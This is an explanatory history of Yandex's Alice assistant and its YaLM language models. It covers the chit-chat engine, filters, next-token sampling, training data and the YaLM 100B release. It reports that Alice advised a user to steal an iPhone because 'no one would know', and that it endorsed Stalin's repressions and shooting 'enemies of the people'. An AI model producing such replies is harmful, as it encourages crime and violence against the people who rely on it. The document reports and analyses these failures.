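Bilenko said that Alice had learned from conversations on the web, news articles and a little Russian literature. Users soon found that this material could produce bad advice. Global Voices describes a user who told Alice he wanted a new iPhone but had no money. Alice advised stealing one, and when the user objected that this was a crime, it replied that no one would know. Both replies fit the conversation and would be jokes between friends, but here they came from a product that Yandex offered to the public.

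Alice was also inconsistent. It said it loved the Moscow football club CSKA, named Zenit of St Petersburg as the likely champion, and answered a question about Spartak, another Moscow club, with a Zenit fans' chant. Its engine had no fixed opinions. It fitted each reply to the last few lines of conversation, and it had learned from messages by people who supported different teams.

The science site N+1 set two phones running Alice to talk to each other. In Russian, past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender. The conversation opens with an apology in the feminine form, *ne ponyala* ("I didn't understand"), but a few lines later Alice says *ya i ne zabyl* ("I hadn't forgotten"), in the masculine. The apology looks like a line written for Alice, while the later reply probably came from something a man had written. A language model trained on men's messages could also produce the masculine form,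 so the verb is better evidence about the training data than about how Alice produced the reply.

Other users asked about politics. Asked when Putin would leave, Alice answered "Never, obviously". It replied "It's yours" when asked who owns Crimea, which Russia had annexed from Ukraine in 2014. Siri passed the same question to a web search.

Worse replies emerged within two weeks. The Telegraph's *Russian AI chatbot found supporting Stalin and violence two weeks after launch* (2017) drew on conversations posted by a Facebook user, Darya Chermoshanskaya. Alice responded positively to questions about Stalin's rule in the 1930s and about domestic violence, and said that "enemies of the people" must be shot. The subjects of the questions may have made such replies more likely. A network that matches the current conversation with earlier ones will tend to answer a question about Stalin's terror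 with what people wrote when arguing about it, and some of those people defended it.

These examples show that a reply could fit the conversation well and still be one Yandex did not want. They can't be used to estimate how often Alice went wrong, because users mostly post the replies that surprise them.

### Filters and prepared answers

Yandex had expected some trouble. The day after the launch, Bilenko told Chatbots Magazine that the company had spent a lot of time managing content because of "all the poor language on the internet" (*The Yandex Chatbot*, 2017). It had blacklisted certain terms and phrases and tried to filter replies beforehand, and users could flag the bad ones that got through.

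A blacklist works for swear words but misses replies that are offensive only in context. When a user asked how Alice viewed America, it answered "Positively", which is harmless. East-West Digital News (EWDN) reported in *After praising stalinism, Yandex’s AI assistant takes on Putin* that Alice also "felt positively" about the Stalinist repressions. A list of forbidden words can't allow the first answer and block the second, so the filter also has to account for the question.

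After the Telegraph's report, Yandex conceded that Alice had offended users "in a few cases". A spokesman said the company reviewed all feedback and made changes so that flagged content would not appear again. These changes dealt with replies one at a time, after somebody had seen them. Yandex also prepared answers in advance, and by December Bilenko acknowledged that some had to be hand-coded to keep Alice from being too inappropriate.

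The measures did not catch everything. In the summer of 2018, users found that Alice answered the question "why Putin lies" with "he knows no other way", as Meduza's *A Russian-speaking virtual assistant briefly rips into Vladimir Putin* (2018) reports. Another reply put the president's rumoured wealth at $300 billion or more. By the morning of 6 August, Alice had stopped answering such questions and instead changed the subject or offered a web search. The sudden change across differently worded questions suggests that Yandex had begun to filter the topic, but the company did not respond to Meduza's calls. By 2024, Russian officials were complaining that Alice avoided questions about the war in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

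### From phones to speakers

The unwanted replies do not seem to have slowed Alice's growth. It started in Yandex's search app for phones and in a beta version for Windows. By December 2017 it had 1.5 million daily users, according to Bilenko. Yandex's *An update on our intelligent assistant Alice* (2018) reported tens of millions of interactions a day by May 2018. By then Alice was also in the desktop browser, the taxi app and Yandex.Navigator, which more than 18 million drivers used each month.

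Yandex also let other companies add functions, called skills, to Alice. A bank or an airline, for example, could build a service for its customers. Bilenko wrote that the skill store had more than 4,000 skills within its first month.

In May 2018 Yandex introduced its first smart speaker, Yandex.Station. A phone is usually close to its user, but a smart speaker has to pick up a voice from across the room while playing music. Yandex used software from a German research institute, Fraunhofer IIS (2018), to reduce background noise and the echo of the device's own sound. Cheaper speakers from other manufacturers followed that November, and Yandex released a smaller Station in 2019. In June 2020 the audio equipment maker JBL introduced two speakers with Alice in Russia, one of them portable.

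The growing audience helped Yandex improve speech recognition, since people's requests gave SpeechKit more examples of noise, slang and regional accents to learn from. Choosing a single good reply also mattered more on smart speakers. On a phone, Alice could fall back on a page of search results, but the first Station had no screen of its own.

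## Generating text: the YaLM family, 2021–2022

YaLM, short for "Yet another Language Model", is Yandex's family of transformers that write new text rather than pick from replies someone has already written. Yandex put YaLM models into its search engine and into Alice in 2021, and in June 2022 it released the largest, YaLM 100B, for anyone to download.

### Predicting the next token

YaLM models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

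During training, the model reads real text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Yandex gives the example "Humpty Dumpty sat on a…", where "wall" should be more likely than "running". The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If "wall" gets 0.2, the error is 1.61. If a change in the parameters raises that to 0.5, the error falls to 0.69. Training lowers the average error over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct tokens.

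YATI is also a transformer, but it takes a query and a page together as input and outputs a relevance score. When Yandex trained YATI to predict hidden words, the network could use the words on both sides of each gap. A model that generates text can use only the words to the left, because the later ones haven't been generated yet, so its attention step gives later tokens a weight of zero. It also has to run once for every token it adds, whereas YATI scores a page in a single run.

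To write, the model turns its score for each possible token into a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the choice is:

P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T)

In this example, the text begins "In autumn it often", an opening adapted from Vladimir Mayorov's 2025 lecture on neural language models. The only candidates for the next word are "rains", "snows" and "freezes", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0.

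| Temperature | rains | snows | freezes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The scripts on Yandex's *YaLM 100B* page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, use top-p sampling by default. This method keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, then discards the rest. For example, with a level of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, if the two most probable tokens are "rains" and "snows" and their combined probability is 0.91, the method discards "freezes" and divides its probability between them. Another script always takes the most probable token, which Yandex recommends for solving problems from a few examples.

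Neither method checks whether a sentence is true. A false statement that resembles many sentences in the training text can get a high probability at every step.

### Writing and sorting in Yandex's products

Yandex first used YaLM at large scale with Y1, its search update of 10 June 2021. The YaLM models had up to 13 billion parameters. Yandex said they produced up to 17% of Alice's "interactive replies", wrote captions for search results and helped rank quick answers.

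The 17% figure is an upper limit, and Yandex did not define an interactive reply. Even so, it implies that at least 83% of these replies still came from elsewhere, presumably the older chit-chat engine and prepared answers. It measures how much Yandex used the model, not whether users preferred the generated replies. The effect on search is just as hard to isolate, because the same update included more than 2,100 other improvements.

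In December 2021 Yandex announced that Alice could make up stories with its users. According to Yandex's *Yet another Conference 2021* (2021), Alice asks questions and builds the plot from the answers. A language model can do this by continuing the text of the plot so far and the user's latest answer, whereas stored replies could not adapt to such a story.

By 2022 Yandex counted more than 20 services that used YaLM. Russian Search News lists several, and their tasks differ considerably in how much text the model has to write.

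| Where Yandex used YaLM | Task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Replies and stories | Writing |
| Search | Captions and cards with quick answers | Writing |
| Advertising and site descriptions | Short promotional or descriptive texts | Writing |
| Yandex Services, a site for hiring people | Improving descriptions of orders | Probably rewriting |
| Search | Ranking quick answers | Scoring |
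| Q, a question-and-answer site | Finding the topic of a question | Sorting |
| Video | Finding key points | Mainly sorting |

A model that generates text can also score existing text by calculating its probability. Suppose a query has two candidate answers. The model gives the two tokens of answer A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and each of the four tokens of answer B a probability of 0.6. The products are 0.20 for A and 0.13 for B, but multiplying puts the longer answer at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Taking the square root for A and the fourth root for B gives per-token averages of 0.45 and 0.60, so B ranks first.

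Yandex did not say in its announcement whether YaLM ranked quick answers this way. Engineers can also have a model write a label such as "relevant", or make it much more like YATI by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score.

A model that ranks quick answers badly will promote a poor answer, but the text still comes from a source that the user can check. When a model writes a caption or reply itself, it can introduce a false statement that appears in no source.

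### Why there were several sizes

The YaLM family ranged from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Larger models generally predict text better, but they need more memory and more computation for every token. At two bytes per parameter, which is common for running such models, the parameters alone take up about 2 GB in the smallest model and 200 GB in the largest.

| Parameters | Memory | Where Yandex used this size |
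|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | Bilingual Balaboba, 2022 |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | Largest models in Y1, 2021 |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | YaLM 100B, 2022 |

The smallest of these models fits easily on one processor with 32 GB of memory, and the middle one barely fits. YaLM 100B has to be split across several processors, and Yandex tested it on four with 80 GB each and on eight with 32 GB each. Each processor holds a slice of the large parameter tables, and the processors have to combine their partial results repeatedly for every token.

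Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A 50-token reply therefore takes about 300 billion operations with a 3-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion with a 100-billion-parameter model. That is a large difference for a service with as many users as Alice. Captions and site descriptions are less urgent because a company can generate and store them in advance, so a slower model may be acceptable for them.

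### Balaboba

Balaboba, which Yandex launched in 2021, let the public try YaLM directly. A user typed a word or two and chose a style, such as a short story, a recipe, instructions or folk wisdom, and the model wrote the rest. It could invent a plot from the name of a film.

Yandex wrote that the model could pick up a new kind of text from between five and a few dozen examples. For folk wisdom, it said it had used only a few well-known sayings, including "better late than never". The usual method is to put the examples before the user's words. A text that begins with several proverbs most probably continues with another, so the model writes one without any change to its parameters. This helps explain how one family of models could spread to more than 20 services so quickly.

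In 2022 Yandex released a version of Balaboba that worked in Russian and English. Yandex called the model behind it a "light version" of YaLM 100B with 3 billion parameters. Russian Search News reports that the training text was half English and half Russian, while only a quarter of YaLM 100B's was English. If both figures are right, Yandex trained the small model separately rather than simply shrinking the large one.

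The main visible safeguard was a warning that the network did not really know what it was saying and might say anything. It asked users not to take offence and reminded them to check that any text they shared was neither offensive nor illegal. This left much of the responsibility with users, which is easier to justify for a toy people try out of curiosity than for a voice assistant in the home.

Yandex also removed repetitive, unfinished or unnatural text from the training data. This improves the style of the output but does little about its content, since well-written insults would not be removed.

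### Training YaLM 100B

Yandex trained YaLM 100B on 300 billion tokens over about 65 days, using 800 Nvidia A100 processors. The table shows Yandex's breakdown of the training text by share, with token counts calculated from those shares.

| Source | Share | Tokens, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Russian web pages from Yandex's search index | 49% | 147 billion |
| The Pile, an open collection of English text | 25% | 75 billion |
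| News from the search index | 12% | 36 billion |
| Russian books | 10% | 30 billion |
| Taiga, a collection of Russian texts | 3% | 9 billion |
| Conversations from social media | 1.5% | 4.5 billion |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.5% | 1.5 billion |

(The shares are rounded and add up to 101%. The model also read some parts up to three times, so the amount of different text was smaller than 300 billion tokens.)

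Yandex began with about 100 TB of web pages and kept about 1 TB. It grouped near-identical texts using locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar texts the same short code and so avoids comparing every page with every other. It kept one text from each group. It then discarded texts that were too short or too long, or that had too few natural sentences, and removed sites full of repetitive text, such as online shops.

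Another filter used entropy, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A page that repeats "buy tyres" a hundred times has very low entropy, and a page of random characters has very high entropy. Yandex discarded both extremes.

The last filter was a classifier. As examples of good text, Yandex collected pages linked in Russian-language tweets that had at least one reply. It trained the classifier to tell these pages from random ones, then dropped the pages with low scores. This is an easy way to find text that people care about, but people also reply to tweets to argue, so the method may favour divisive pages along with well-written ones. None of the filters on Yandex's list was designed to remove abuse or falsehoods.

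A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. YaLM 100B has 10¹¹ parameters and was trained on 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, so its training would have taken about 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or 1.8 × 10²³, operations. This is an estimate, not a figure from Yandex.

The estimate works out to about 40 trillion operations a second for each of the 800 processors over the 65 days, roughly an eighth of the A100's rated maximum. No large training run reaches the maximum, because the processors spend time exchanging results, but an eighth is low, and the 65 days may well include interruptions or slow stretches.

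### The open release

Yandex released YaLM 100B on 23 June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Yandex's chief executive had resigned that month after the European Union put him on its sanctions list. The company itself was not under sanctions, according to its *Form 20-F* for 2021, the annual report it files with the American securities regulator. But the United States, the EU and other governments had imposed strict controls on exports of some hardware and software to Russia, which probably made it harder for Yandex to buy another cluster like the one it had used to train the model.

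Yandex presented the release as a way to keep research open. It argued that training such a model takes millions of dollars and years of work, so only large companies could do it, and that progress might slow unless they shared what they had learned.

The Apache 2.0 licence allows both research and commercial use. Yandex published the trained parameters, the vocabulary, code for running the model and training records. The published code was a slightly modified standard example from Microsoft's DeepSpeed library, and Yandex noted that it had trained the model with different code. Outsiders could therefore use and adapt YaLM 100B but not repeat its training, especially because the largest part of the data came from Yandex's own search index.

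Yandex also called the model the largest of its kind, and whether that is correct depends on the wording. The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model* limits the claim to GPT-like models, which generate text token by token, with an open licence that permits commercial use. The day before, Meta had released a model with 66 billion parameters and called it the largest unrestricted open-source model to date. YaLM 100B was about 50% larger. Meta had made a model with 175 billion parameters available a month earlier, but only to researchers.

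Yandex's claim therefore holds against both of Meta's models, as long as it includes the condition about the licence. Silicon Republic's *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model* (2022) words the claim more loosely, as "freely available for English", so the comparison with Meta's larger model depends on whether access for researchers counts as free. Far larger models also existed, including one with 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and Nvidia, and the number of parameters does not measure a model's quality.

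### Tests of quality and safety

Yandex's GitHub page for YaLM 100B includes no benchmark results or safety evaluation, and neither does Yandex's *YaLM 100B* model card, the short description that accompanies the download. Yandex's *yalm-100b* file list contains the model and its training records but no evaluation file. A developer considering building a product on the model would have had to test it first.

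Outside researchers soon did some of this work. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison from Stanford University, measured how often models continued a piece of text with something toxic. When the opening was harmless, YaLM 100B did so 2.8% of the time, and the highest rate for any model was 3.4%, from a version of GPT-3. When the opening was itself toxic, YaLM's rate rose to 15.7%, and eight other models also reached at least 10%. On this test, YaLM was easy to lead into toxic text. Alice had shown the same weakness in 2017, when leading questions about Stalin drew replies that defended him.

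The results on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, were worse. Some of its questions give enough information for a definite answer. Others don't, so a model that picks one of the people described may be relying on a stereotype. YaLM 100B and the 11-billion-parameter T5 showed the strongest bias on both kinds of question, and YaLM was also among the less accurate models. The Stanford comparison suggests interpreting accuracy and bias together, since a model that often misunderstands the question has more chances to fall back on a stereotype. These tests were in English, which made up only a quarter of YaLM's training text, so they are weaker evidence of how it behaved in Russian.

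*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues, 2023) lists a YaLM model with a score of 71.1 on Russian SuperGLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks on which people score 81.1. The entry is labelled "YaLM P-tune" and gives no model size, so the score cannot be attributed to YaLM 100B. P-tuning trains a small set of extra input vectors for each task and leaves the model's own parameters unchanged.

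The average combines very different results on individual tasks. On a reading test in which several answers can be correct, this YaLM model scored 89.2 and people scored 80.6. When it had to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event, it scored 83.4, against 98.2 for people. On a test of what a pronoun refers to, it scored 66.9, the same as almost every other model in the comparison, which suggests that most of the models gave the more common answer every time and had not learned the task.

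YaLM's overall score was far above the 50.5 of ruGPT-3-large, a Russian model of the same general type with 760 million parameters. However, ruGPT-3 was not trained on the tasks, and tuning may explain much of the gap. FRED-T5-XL, which Zmitrovich and colleagues built themselves, scored 75.2 with only 1.74 billion parameters after they trained it on the tasks. A suitable design and direct training could matter more than size, at least for understanding short texts.

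Yandex added YaLM's successor, YandexGPT, to Alice in May 2023, after further training it on hundreds of thousands of well-written answers. Interfax's *Yandex to open YandexGPT to testing for business customers* (2023) identifies the model as YaLM 2.0. Open models pretrained for Russian were still scarce in 2025, but in September 2026 Yandex released two that it had trained from scratch. One has 35 billion parameters (Computerra, 2026) and uses only about 600 million at a time, and the other has 80 billion (CNews, 2026) and uses about 3 billion.
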